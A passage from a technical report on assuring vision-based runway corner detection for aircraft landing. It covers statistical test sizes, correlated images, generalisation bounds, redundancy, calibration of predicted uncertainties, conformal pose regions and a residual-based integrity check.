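Networks trained on only one kind of daylight had losses of 69 to 103 at night (the top three entries of the night column), at least twenty times their losses in the condition they were trained on. Switching to another kind of daylight increased their losses little by comparison, so a test confined to daylight would have suggested that these networks coped well with changing light.

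The combined network in the bottom row had trained on about 45,000 night images, a quarter of its training data, so night was a known condition for it, although Paul and colleagues take the row as an example of the network's ability to generalise across conditions. Its night loss of 15.7 was about four to six times the daytime losses, so night is harder even with training. The daytime images did help, since the network trained only on night images had a night loss of 21.6. But the broader training increased the loss in overcast weather to more than twice that of the network trained only on overcast images.

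The loss combines lateral position and heading in one number. If it adds squared metres to squared degrees, which the report doesn't specify, a loss of 15.7 could come from a typical lateral error of 4 m, a typical heading error of 4° or smaller errors in both. These cases would have quite different implications for steering requirements. Averaging over conditions also hides how much the loss varies between them. Pooled over all 26,396 test images, the combined network's loss is 6.4, which is nearly twice its daytime values and less than half its value at night.

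It is unclear why the networks fail at night. The dataset's creators shifted every image to the same average brightness during preparation, so the darkness of night images alone does not explain the failure. The networks may fail because runway lights form a different pattern from painted markings, but nobody has tested this on them.

All five networks were trained and tested on the same simulated runway, so the table doesn't show how they would perform on new runways. It also lacks the most useful experiment, training one network on all three daytime conditions and testing it at night. That would show whether training on varied daylight improves performance at night more than training on a single kind does. Developers of a corner estimator could run the same experiment for each condition in their ODD, reporting pixel and pose errors separately. The night result would matter even for a system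 approved only for daylight, because it indicates how large the position error could be if an aircraft arrives after sunset and the input filter fails to block the images.

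## How much a finite test can prove

To measure how often a network breaks its safety requirement, testers have to count failures, meaning outputs whose error exceeds the tolerance, such as the 0.7 pixels derived earlier for a distance of 2 km. A mean pixel error doesn't show how often this happens. The number of trials limits how low a failure rate the test can support, however good the network is.

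### No failures in n trials

Let the network fail with unknown probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, testers rule out every value of $p$ that would have made a failure-free result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

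| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 approaches | 6,000 approaches |
| 1 in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 approaches |
| 1 in 20 million approaches | 60 million approaches |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

The top row is the allowance for the network in the earlier example, and a large test programme could show that the network meets it. Balduzzi and colleagues describe flight tests in Florida in March 2021 in which two flights produced 18 approaches. At that rate, 6,000 approaches would take about 670 flights. The bottom row is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. Testing to that limit would take three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

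A network needs to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on 1 approach in 2,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 6,000 approaches without a failure, while one that fails on 1 in 20,000 has about a 74% chance. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 9,500 approaches to support the same claim, and testers have to choose the plan before they start. If they extend the test whenever a failure occurs, they give a bad network extra chances to pass.

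### Images that fail together

The formula counts independent trials, and images of the same runway are not independent. If worn paint hides a corner in one picture, it probably hides it in the next. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between failures on two images of the same runway, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all images of a runway pass or fail together. For $m$ runways with $b$ images each, the variance of the measured failure rate is $1+(b-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent images. The effective sample size is therefore

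$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mb}{1+(b-1)\rho}.$$

The validation set that Dario and colleagues split off by runway has 1,458 images from 5 runways, or about 292 per runway. With a correlation of 0.1,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1458}{1+290.6\times0.1}\approx 48 .$$

This 0.1 is an assumed value, and five runways are too few to estimate the real one well. The bound depends heavily on it:

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of images | Bound after no failures |
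|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,458 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 373 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 48 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

More images of the same runways would hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches $m/\rho$ as $b$ grows. That limit is 50 here, so ten times as many images would raise the effective sample size from 48 to just under 50.

Putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation, because the correlation alone does not determine the chance of seeing no failures. If 45% of runways are troublesome, and the network fails on 17% of the images of each of these and on none of the others, the correlation is about 0.1 and the overall failure rate is 7.6%. A random draw of five runways would include no troublesome ones 5% of the time, and the test would then show no failures even though the true rate is above the 6% in the table.

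Counting runways avoids the need to assume a correlation. If a runway fails when any of its test images exceeds the tolerance, five runways without a failure give

$$1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45 ,$$

so up to 45% of runways could still be failing ones. Bringing that down to 1% takes 299 runways. LARDv2 reserves about 130 airports for testing, and a clean result on all of them would limit the share of failing airports to about 2.3%. Even that figure assumes that the airports are a random sample of those the aircraft will use, whereas LARDv2 took its airports from a list of the 300 busiest.

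Errors also persist within an approach. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in most of their network's outputs stay correlated for about 3 seconds. At six images a second, 18 consecutive images then count as about one independent image, and a 90-second approach of 540 images counts as about 30. That figure is probably too high, because their calculation subtracts each approach's average error before comparing images and so leaves out any error that is constant throughout an approach, such as one caused by the runway itself.

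### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers another route from a dataset to performance in service. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's average error on a dataset, $E_{\text{in}}$, and its average error on everything it will encounter, $E_{\text{out}}$. It usually has the form

$$P\bigl(E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}<\varepsilon\bigr)>1-\delta ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted gap and $\delta$ is the chance of having drawn a misleading dataset. If the error measure is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the average error is the failure rate. The bound concerns this average, unlike coverage guarantees, which attach an error interval to each single prediction.

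EASA and Daedalean reviewed two families of such bounds in their 2020 report, and Balduzzi and colleagues summarise the result. One uses the training data and the model's complexity, while the other uses a separate evaluation set and does not depend on the model's internals.

A simple textbook bound shows why complexity causes trouble. If the training algorithm picks one of $M$ possible networks after seeing $n$ independent images, the gap in failure rate is at most

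$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln M$ is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, $\varepsilon$ is about 15. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take about 110 billion training images.

Balduzzi and colleagues report the same problem with the classical Vapnik–Chervonenkis bounds, which measure complexity differently. Newer bounds use the fact that engineers can often compress a trained network, or change its weights slightly, without much effect on its output. These bounds are not vacuous, but they are still very loose. One that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, for the ImageNet collection of photographs, guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% for a network with a measured accuracy of 65%. Networks generalise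 far better than these bounds guarantee, so a loose bound isn't evidence that a network generalises poorly.

Developers fix the network before testing it on the evaluation data, so $M=1$ and the complexity term disappears. With 50,000 independent images and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is then about 0.55 percentage points. If the developers instead test 20 networks on those images and keep the best, $M=20$ and the gap rises to 0.77 points. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) allows several models to be run on the test set only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantee may no longer hold.

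Balduzzi and colleagues calculated an evaluation-based bound for their landing network, which returns six quantities describing the runway's shape in the image. They divided each error by the standard deviation the network had predicted for it and assumed that these normalised errors follow a normal distribution. For illustration, they also assumed a test set of one million images with the same averages as their validation set. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended, the average normalised error was 0.284, and the bound places the true average between 0.255 and 0.313. There are twelve such intervals, for the average and standard deviation of each of the six outputs, and the probability that at least one is wrong is about one in ten million.

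These intervals are narrow, but they depend on several generous choices. Counting 18 consecutive images as one independent image would widen the interval for the average about fourfold. The calculation leaves out one runway on which the errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. The result therefore applies only to runways that resemble the remaining ones, and nobody can say in advance which new runways those are. Most importantly, the intervals limit only the average and the spread, so any conclusion about rare large errors depends on assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. In Balduzzi and colleagues' plots, the errors depart from that distribution mainly at the extremes, where the dangerous ones are.

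By one estimate, a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, then six weeks of labelling by 20 people. That flight time is about 1,850 approaches of 90 seconds each. If none of them contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 620 approaches, so even this dataset would be too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 2,000.

Both families of bounds also assume that the dataset and the images in service come from the same probability distribution. Suppose that 1% of approaches in service take place at dusk, the network fails on 10% of those, and the test contains no dusk approaches. Dusk alone then adds one failure per 1,000 approaches, twice the network's allowance, and a larger test without dusk would not reveal it. According to Cima and colleagues, any guarantee requires checking that inputs fit the development distribution. That check excludes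 unfamiliar images, but Dario and colleagues point out that a model can also fail on familiar ones.

### The case against testing for one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic argument that testing can't establish the low failure rates sought in aviation. Their example is a system that is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a 10-hour mission, which implies an average of about $10^{10}$ hours between failures. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a failure is 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and a good estimate would require more than one failure.

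Developers could try to estimate reliability by removing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining to correct one failure changes many weights and can introduce new failures.

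Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior belief. For someone who starts with practically no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system with $t$ failure-free hours will survive another $t_0$ is

$$\frac{t}{t+t_0}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is only one half. To bring the probability of failure in the next hour down to $10^{-9}$, the system would need to have run for a billion hours without failing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

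Faster testing can reduce the time needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli accept that this could work for a system that rarely receives an input and can process test inputs quickly, but they exclude it as a solution for real-time control. With rendered images, though, a thousand machines running at LARDv2's speeds could produce one image for each of three billion simulated approaches in roughly three to eight months, with the correct corners labeled automatically. The images would repeat the same few hundred airports, only in conditions the renderer can draw. Testing on them would tightly bound the failure rate in the simulator, but would give no comparable bound on how the simulator differs from the world.

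Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic. He shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but thinks it is unlikely to be practical in every such case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who does only what a standard requires may miss opportunities to reduce risk. A network allowance of 1 in 2,000 approaches looks like a case worth quantifying.

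### Redundant channels

The usual reply to Butler and Finelli is to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. If three versions of a program vote, the system fails only when at least two err on the same input. For independent versions with failure probability $p$, this has probability

$$3p^2-2p^3\approx3p^2 .$$

With $p=10^{-6}$ and one run per second, the system fails about once in $10^8$ hours if failures are independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

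The claim that different versions of a program fail independently therefore needs evidence, and the available evidence is discouraging. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. They rejected the independence model at 99% confidence.

A long test without joint failures doesn't establish independence either. If versions each fail once in $10^5$ hours and fail together once in $10^7$, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times too low. The three-camera system that Paul and colleagues describe would need evidence about joint failures too, however well each camera's network performed alone.

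The same difficulty affects a network whose estimates are checked by a monitor and by comparison with another navigation source. The earlier budget allows the network to fail on 1 approach in 2,000 and each check to miss 1 in 100 of the errors that reach it. If the three fail independently, testers can examine them separately, using 6,000 approaches for the network and about 300 bad estimates for each check. Without independence, they have to test the monitor on the network's real failures, and collecting 300 of those takes 600,000 approaches. The comparison then needs 300 errors that the monitor has also missed, which takes 60 million approaches. Testing the whole system for 1 failure in 20 million takes the same number, so dividing it into parts does not reduce the testing required.

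A more promising arrangement pairs the complex channel with one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Littlewood and John Rushby analysed this case in 2012. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel has any relevant fault. Once these two numbers are fixed, the complex channel's failure on a particular demand has no bearing on whether the simple one is faultless, so

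$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\,p_B .$$

With $p_A=5\times10^{-4}$ and $p_B=10^{-4}$, the product is $5\times10^{-8}$. Tests can support $p_A$, but $p_B$ has to come from proof or very thorough analysis. In a landing system, the simple channel would count as "faultless" only if its sensor were also accurate enough to expose every dangerous keypoint error. Few position sensors are likely to be that accurate. The people who estimate the two probabilities may also be wrong about both for the same reason.

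### Evidence from before the test

Developers rarely start with no information, so another reply is to give credit for earlier evidence. In a simple Bayesian model, if that evidence is worth $m$ failure-free trials, a further $n$ trials without a failure give a 95% bound of

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{m+n}.$$

Together, 20,000 approaches in previous service and 10,000 in a new test would support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. For a target of one in a billion, the prior evidence would have to be equivalent to three billion approaches, and 6,000 new approaches would add almost nothing.

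Earlier trials count in full only if they used the same weights, camera and operating conditions, so after retraining the developer has to justify how much of the record still applies. Good development practice is also evidence, but nobody has a reliable way to convert it into a number of failure-free approaches. Butler and Finelli conclude that, at ultra-high reliability, the choice between design methods has to rest on extrapolation or reasoning without experiments. A prior strong enough to reach these rates has to rest on them too.

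### Looking for failures where they are likely

If failures are rare in ordinary operation, testers can deliberately sample the conditions that cause them and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of condition $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its density in the test. The estimated failure rate from $n$ test cases is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

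where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the network fails and 0 otherwise. A condition that appears a thousand times too often in the test receives a thousandth of the weight.

A network might fail only when low sun and a large yaw angle coincide. If that combination occurs on 1 approach in 10,000 and the network fails on 1% of those approaches, its overall failure rate is one in a million. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 million approaches with ordinary sampling, but only about 10,000 if every sampled approach has both conditions.

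The saving depends on knowing how common the combination is. If it really occurs on 1 approach in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The test must also cover every condition in which the network can fail. Suppose the network also fails on 10% of approaches to wet runways with fresh tyre marks, and that these too make up 1 approach in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million, but a test restricted to low sun would still give an estimate of one in a million, with the same small standard error. Testers can add ordinary approaches to guard against this, but for failures outside the targeted conditions, those approaches provide only the $3/n$ bound.

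Adaptive methods search for difficult conditions automatically. In one of them, multilevel splitting, testers find conditions that produce errors above, say, 1 pixel, vary them slightly to find errors above 2 pixels, and keep raising the threshold until it reaches the tolerance. If a tenth of the cases at each level reach the next, six levels correspond to a probability of $10^{-6}$, and 1,000 runs per level make only 6,000 runs. The method needs a simulator that reproduces the network's real failures, and it works best when errors grow gradually as conditions worsen. A network that jumps from the correct runway to a parallel one may give no moderate errors for the search to follow. A search for the largest error can still find useful failures to fix, but it gives no failure rate unless the testers record how likely each case is in service.

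## Checking the model's own uncertainty estimates

Many keypoint estimators return a standard deviation with each coordinate. It is meant to show how far to trust the estimate for a given image, which a failure rate measured over thousands of images doesn't show. The pose solver and the filter use the standard deviation to weight their inputs, and a runtime consistency test uses it to judge whether the corners fit one runway, so an understated value affects all three.

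### How a network learns to predict its own error

In their 2025 design, Valentin and colleagues add a small output layer that predicts a variance for each of the eight coordinates. The layer pools the feature maps over the whole window, computes one weighted sum per coordinate, and exponentiates each sum to keep the variance positive. With ResNet18, the layer has about 4,100 weights.

No label gives the correct standard deviation for an image, so training has to supply it indirectly. The loss treats each prediction as a Gaussian distribution and penalises the network when the labelled position was improbable under it. For one coordinate with error $r$ and predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, this Gaussian negative log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

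$$L=\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma .$$

The first term is large when $\sigma$ is small and the error is large, and the second increases with $\sigma$ regardless of the error. If the error is 3 pixels, predicting $\sigma=1$ gives a loss of 4.5, $\sigma=10$ gives about 2.3, and $\sigma=3$ gives the minimum, 1.6. For many similar images with mean squared error $s^2$, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives $\sigma^2=s^2$, so the network minimizes its loss by predicting the true spread of its errors.

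The loss printed in the 2025 paper differs from this formula. For each keypoint it adds half the squared normalised error to $\log|\Sigma|$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the product of the two variances. The Gaussian formula has $\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|$. Written for one coordinate, the printed version is

$$L_{\text{printed}}=\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}+2\ln\sigma,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

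A network that minimised this loss exactly would predict half the correct variance, so its standard deviations would be about 0.71 times the correct size. An interval of one predicted standard deviation either side of the estimate would then contain 52% of Gaussian errors instead of 68%. The formula may not match what the training code computed, so an assessor would have to check the code.

The model also assumes that errors in the eight coordinates are independent and Gaussian. Valentin and colleagues argue that camera noise, lighting and other small independent errors add up, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. This argument is reasonable for ordinary errors of about a pixel, but not when the model places a corner on a taxiway edge, because a single mistake then accounts for nearly the whole error.

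### Calibration and sharpness

Predictions are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Let $q_i(\rho)$ be the value that, according to the model, coordinate $i$ has probability $\rho$ of falling below. Calibration then requires

$$P\bigl(y_i\le q_i(\rho)\bigr)\approx\rho\qquad\text{for every }\rho\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

For Gaussian predictions, about 68% of the labelled positions should lie within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. Testers plot the observed share against the expected share, and a calibrated model's points fall along the diagonal.

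A calibrated prediction can still be useless. Suppose a corner's horizontal position varies across the test windows with a standard deviation of 40 pixels. If the positions are Gaussian, a model that ignores the image and always predicts the average position with a standard deviation of 40 pixels is perfectly calibrated. But the 45 m runway in the earlier example is only 67.5 pixels wide at 2 km, so this output is useless for estimating distance. Testers therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. For a single coordinate, this is the predicted standard deviation.

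For ResNet18 with soft-argmax, Valentin and colleagues report a calibration curve close to the diagonal on the validation images and a typical standard deviation of about 1 pixel. If the errors are Gaussian, that standard deviation matches the network's mean absolute error of 0.80 pixels. The model was slightly overconfident, and they suggest that a safety-critical system might increase every standard deviation by about 20%. The loss as printed would by itself require a 41% increase, so this result doesn't show which formula the code used.

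Such a correction is called recalibration. It leaves the predicted corners alone and multiplies every standard deviation by a factor $c$, which the developers choose from held-out images. One way to choose it is

$$c^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

This method is sensitive to gross errors. If 999 coordinates have errors of exactly one predicted standard deviation and one has an error of forty standard deviations, $c$ is 1.6, so one bad corner widens every interval by 60%. Reading $c$ off the calibration curve avoids this but ignores the size of the gross error. Either way, the developers need to check the result on further images, since a factor fitted to the validation images will look right on those images.

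Understating the standard deviation by 20% matters little near the centre of the distribution but much more in the tails. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the predicted one, 9.6% of errors exceed two predicted standard deviations, instead of 4.6%. Errors beyond five predicted standard deviations are 54 times as frequent as the model predicts.

### What an average over all images can hide

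A calibration curve pools all the test images, so overconfidence on one group can cancel underconfidence on another. Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 1 pixel for every image. Its errors really have a standard deviation of 0.85 pixels on the 80% of images taken at short range and 2 pixels on the 20% taken at long range. The shares of errors inside each interval are then:

| Interval | Short range | Long range | All images | Stated by the model |
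|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 px | 76% | 38% | 68% | 68% |
| ±2 px | 98% | 68% | 92% | 95% |
| ±3 px | 99.96% | 87% | 97.3% | 99.7% |

The pooled curve looks nearly calibrated, with slight overconfidence for wide intervals. At long range, however, where a one-pixel error corresponds to the most metres, the real errors are twice the predicted size. Increasing every predicted standard deviation by 20% would raise the long-range coverage of the one-standard-deviation interval only from 38% to 45%. Using a separate scaling factor for each distance band would fix this example, but each band would then need enough held-out data of its own.

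Reweighting the validation images cannot reveal miscalibration in conditions the images don't contain. The images behind the 2025 curve almost certainly show known runways in rendered clear daylight. Valentin and colleagues warn that the uncertainties can be calibrated only where the model generalises well, and that elsewhere it may be highly confident and severely wrong. Daedalean's median threshold error was nearly eleven times as large on new runways as on known ones. If the predicted standard deviation had stayed the same, it would have been too small by about that factor. The runway alignment networks trained in daylight had squared-error losses at least twenty times higher at night, which means errors roughly four and a half times larger. Daylight training images contain no examples from which an uncertainty output could learn that increase.

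The validation set is also too small to test the tail. Its 1,261 images have about 10,000 corner coordinates. If the uncertainty estimates were perfectly calibrated and the errors independent, only about one coordinate would fall outside the 99.99% interval. The curve therefore can't confirm that the estimates are calibrated for the much rarer errors that matter for hazardously misleading information.

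### Conformal regions for keypoints

Conformal prediction drops the Gaussian assumption. It takes a trained network as it stands and uses the errors measured on a held-out calibration set to draw a region around each new prediction. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, apply it to a network that returns a heatmap for each keypoint. Their simpler version works as follows:

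1. For each of $n$ calibration images, find the peak $q_k$ of every keypoint's heatmap and the probability $p_k$ at that peak.
2. Multiply $p_k$ by the distance from $q_k$ to the labelled position $y_k$. The product is large when the network is confidently wrong.
3. Keep the largest product over all the keypoints as the image's score, $\max_k p_k\lVert y_k-q_k\rVert$.
4. Choose an error rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores from largest to smallest, and take number $\lfloor(n+1)\epsilon\rfloor$ in the list as the threshold $\alpha$.
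5. On a new image, draw a circle of radius $\alpha/p_k$ around each peak.

With $\alpha=0.6$, for instance, a sharp heatmap with a peak probability of 0.3 gives a radius of 2 pixels, and a blurred one with a peak of 0.05 gives 12. Because the score uses the worst keypoint, the guarantee applies to all of them together:

$$1-\epsilon\ \le\ P(\text{every true keypoint lies in its circle})\ \le\ 1-\epsilon+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

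The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration images, meaning that shuffling them all would not change their joint distribution. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With 200 calibration images and $\epsilon=0.1$, the threshold is the 20th largest calibration score, and the new score exceeds it with probability 20/201.

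Yang and Pavone also offer an elliptical version, which uses the mean and spread of the 100 most probable pixels. An ellipse suits a corner whose position is clear in one direction and blurred in the other.

The runway finder needs a similar margin so that the crop doesn't cut off a corner. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarge predicted bounding boxes on LARD so that they contain the whole runway at a chosen rate. They compute a margin for each side, either in pixels or as a fraction of the box's size. Because any of the four margins can fail, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate among the sides. For 90% coverage overall, each side is allowed a 2.5% error rate. The margins help keep the corners inside the crop, but they don't bound the errors in the corner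 positions estimated from it.

### From regions to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone turn the keypoint regions into an uncertainty set of poses, which contains every pose that projects each known point into its circle or ellipse. Each region gives a quadratic inequality that the pose must satisfy. The true pose is in the set exactly when all the true keypoints are in their regions, so the set has the same coverage as the regions. This assumes that the camera parameters and the positions of the known points are exact.

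A control system needs a single pose and a bound on its error. To find the pose, the method repeatedly picks three keypoints, draws a position for each from its region and solves for the pose. It then averages the solutions that lie in the set. For the bound, it looks for the largest distance from this average to any pose in the set. This is a hard optimisation problem, so the method solves an easier one, a semidefinite relaxation, whose answer can be too large but never too small.

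The test used LineMOD Occlusion, a public dataset of 1,214 images of eight objects on a table, with 200 images for calibration. The set of poses contained the true pose on about 90% of test images for $\epsilon=0.1$ and about 60% for $\epsilon=0.4$. Rates for individual objects were generally within 5 percentage points of the target and mostly above it. Whenever the set contained the true pose, the computed error bound was at least as large as the real error.

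The 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. The threshold is chosen so that about 90% of the calibration images pass. If the true coverage on the other images were 85%, the reported figure would be about 86%. Coverage also varies with the calibration set, because the guarantee is an average over all possible sets. For a single set of 200 images, the theory gives a coverage that varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

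Some of the rotation bounds were 180°, which excludes no orientation. Yang and Pavone traced them mainly to an egg box whose symmetry had apparently led annotators to label it inconsistently. Its keypoint regions were ten times larger than those of the other objects. Yang and Pavone consider this an advantage because the large uncertainty alerts the user. However, this works only for inconsistent labels. If all annotators made the same error, the regions would stay small and cover the wrong point.

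Each bound took about 8 seconds to compute on a workstation, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 560 m in that time. A looser relaxation took 0.1 seconds, but with $\epsilon=0.1$ and circular regions it never produced a rotation bound below 100°. In this form, the method is therefore better suited to analysis on the ground than to use during an approach.

### Why a new runway can break the guarantee

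Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence but is still hard to satisfy. Yang and Pavone point out that it typically fails when the calibration images all come from a single video. They consider it satisfied in their experiment because the people who collected the data divided the views around each object into equal pieces and took at most one image from each piece. Their coverage figures therefore apply to new views of the same eight objects, the equivalent of new images of known runways.

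At a new runway, the new score may not be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so coverage is no longer guaranteed. Suppose a corner's errors are Gaussian with equal spread in both directions, and the circle is sized for 90% coverage. If the errors triple at a new airport but the heatmap peaks stay as high, the circle does not grow and coverage falls to 23%. More calibration images from the old runways would make the 90% figure more precise only for those runways.

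One remedy is to make the runway the unit of calibration. The developers give each runway the score of its worst image, and the resulting region covers every image of a new runway with the stated probability, if that runway is exchangeable with the others. With $n$ runways and an error rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold exists only if $(n+1)\epsilon\ge1$, so an error rate of 1 in 10 needs at least 9 runways and 1 in 2,000 needs 1,999. The roughly 130 test airports in LARDv2 could support an error rate of 1 in 131 at best, and the region would then depend entirely on the worst image at the worst airport and might well be too large to be useful.

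### Carrying Gaussian uncertainty into pose

A faster method treats the projection as a straight-line function near the estimated pose. Let $H$ hold the number of pixels by which each coordinate moves when each pose component changes by one unit, and let $\Sigma_{\text{px}}$ be the covariance matrix of the keypoint errors, which holds their variances and the covariances between them. The covariance of the pose is then

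$$\Sigma_{\text{pose}}=\bigl(H^\top\Sigma_{\text{px}}^{-1}H\bigr)^{-1}.$$

In the 2 km example, with known attitude and only the two near corners, one pixel of runway width is worth 29.6 m along the track and one pixel of common shift is worth 0.67 m sideways. Suppose each corner's horizontal error has a standard deviation of 1 pixel:

| Errors at the two corners | Along-track standard deviation | Sideways standard deviation |
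|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42 m | 0.47 m |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 23 m | 0.61 m |

Correlated errors partly cancel in the width and reinforce each other in the shift. A network that returns only a standard deviation per coordinate does not report this correlation. If its errors are correlated, the formula overestimates the uncertainty along the track and underestimates it sideways.

*Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* compares this linear method with two slower ones. Noise sampling perturbs the corners at random, solves for the pose each time and measures the spread of the solutions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) generates poses in proportion to how well they fit the corners and a prior belief about the position. The experiments used 300 simulated poses and added simulated noise to the corners instead of running a network.

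| Noise on the corners | Result |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | All three methods calibrated, with similar sharpness |
| Correlated Gaussian, correlation modelled | Much the same, with more estimates of very high uncertainty |
| Correlated Gaussian, correlation ignored | All three sharper but overconfident |
| Long-tailed | Linear method miscalibrated; the other two calibrated, MCMC sharper |

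The long-tailed noise came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel in three-quarters of draws and 3 pixels in the rest. Errors above 5 pixels are about six times as common under this mixture as under a single Gaussian with the same variance. The sampling methods handled this noise because they had the correct noise distribution. A network that outputs only a standard deviation doesn't provide that distribution, so replacing the linear method with MCMC would not by itself solve the problem. The prior for MCMC was also centred on the true position, which is unavailable in flight. Poorly placed priors made the predictions less sharp, though they stayed calibrated.

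The linear method took 0.4 milliseconds per pose, while the others took 53 to 311 milliseconds, depending on the number of samples. At 30 images a second, only the linear method would finish before the next image arrived.

If the model understates its keypoint uncertainties, the pose protection levels will be too small by the same factor, because Bruvik and colleagues show that these levels are proportional to the keypoint standard deviation. In their example, the part of the protection level that covers ordinary noise extends to about 4.6 standard deviations of pose error, which Gaussian errors should exceed 5 times in a million. If the true standard deviation were 1.2 times the predicted one, errors would exceed that limit about 28 times as often. Bruvik and colleagues therefore require developers to validate the calibration before operational use.

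Filtering over time can make the estimates miscalibrated again. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators* reports a test on real sensor data from one landing approach, in which a Kalman filter received a new pose estimate at most once a second. The filter assumes that successive errors are uncorrelated, but at that spacing their correlation had only fallen to below a third of its maximum. The filtered estimates were twice as sharp, and each position component was still calibrated on its own, but the three were no longer calibrated jointly because the filter's estimate of how their errors vary together was wrong. This matters on a descent path. Suppose the estimate puts the aircraft exactly on a 3° path. If the aircraft is really 100 m farther out and 5 m higher, it is still on the path, but if it is 100 m farther out and 5 m lower, it is about 10 m below the path.

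## Catching faulty keypoints in operation

A network can badly misplace a corner and still return a small standard deviation, especially on an unfamiliar image. The runway's shape provides a check that works in flight without labels. The runway's length and width are known from a survey, so the four estimated corners must look like a runway of that size seen from some pose.

The method comes from satellite navigation. A receiver needs four satellites to find its position and clock error, and measurements from any further satellites must agree with that solution. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) tests whether they do. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes two functions of RAIM, which are to detect a satellite failure and to calculate the largest position errors that the detection is not expected to catch. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues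 adapted the first function to runway corners, and in 2026 Bruvik and colleagues adapted the second. Both used the mathematics that Joerger, Chan and Pervan had set out for satellites in *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (2014).

### The residual test

For each image, the test works as follows:

1. The network returns eight coordinates $y_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each.
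2. The solver finds the pose that best fits them, giving uncertain coordinates less weight.
3. The software projects the surveyed corners back into the image from that pose, which gives eight coordinates $\hat y_k$.
4. It divides each mismatch by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up:

$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac{(y_k-\hat y_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

5. If $T$ exceeds a threshold, it rejects the whole set of corners.

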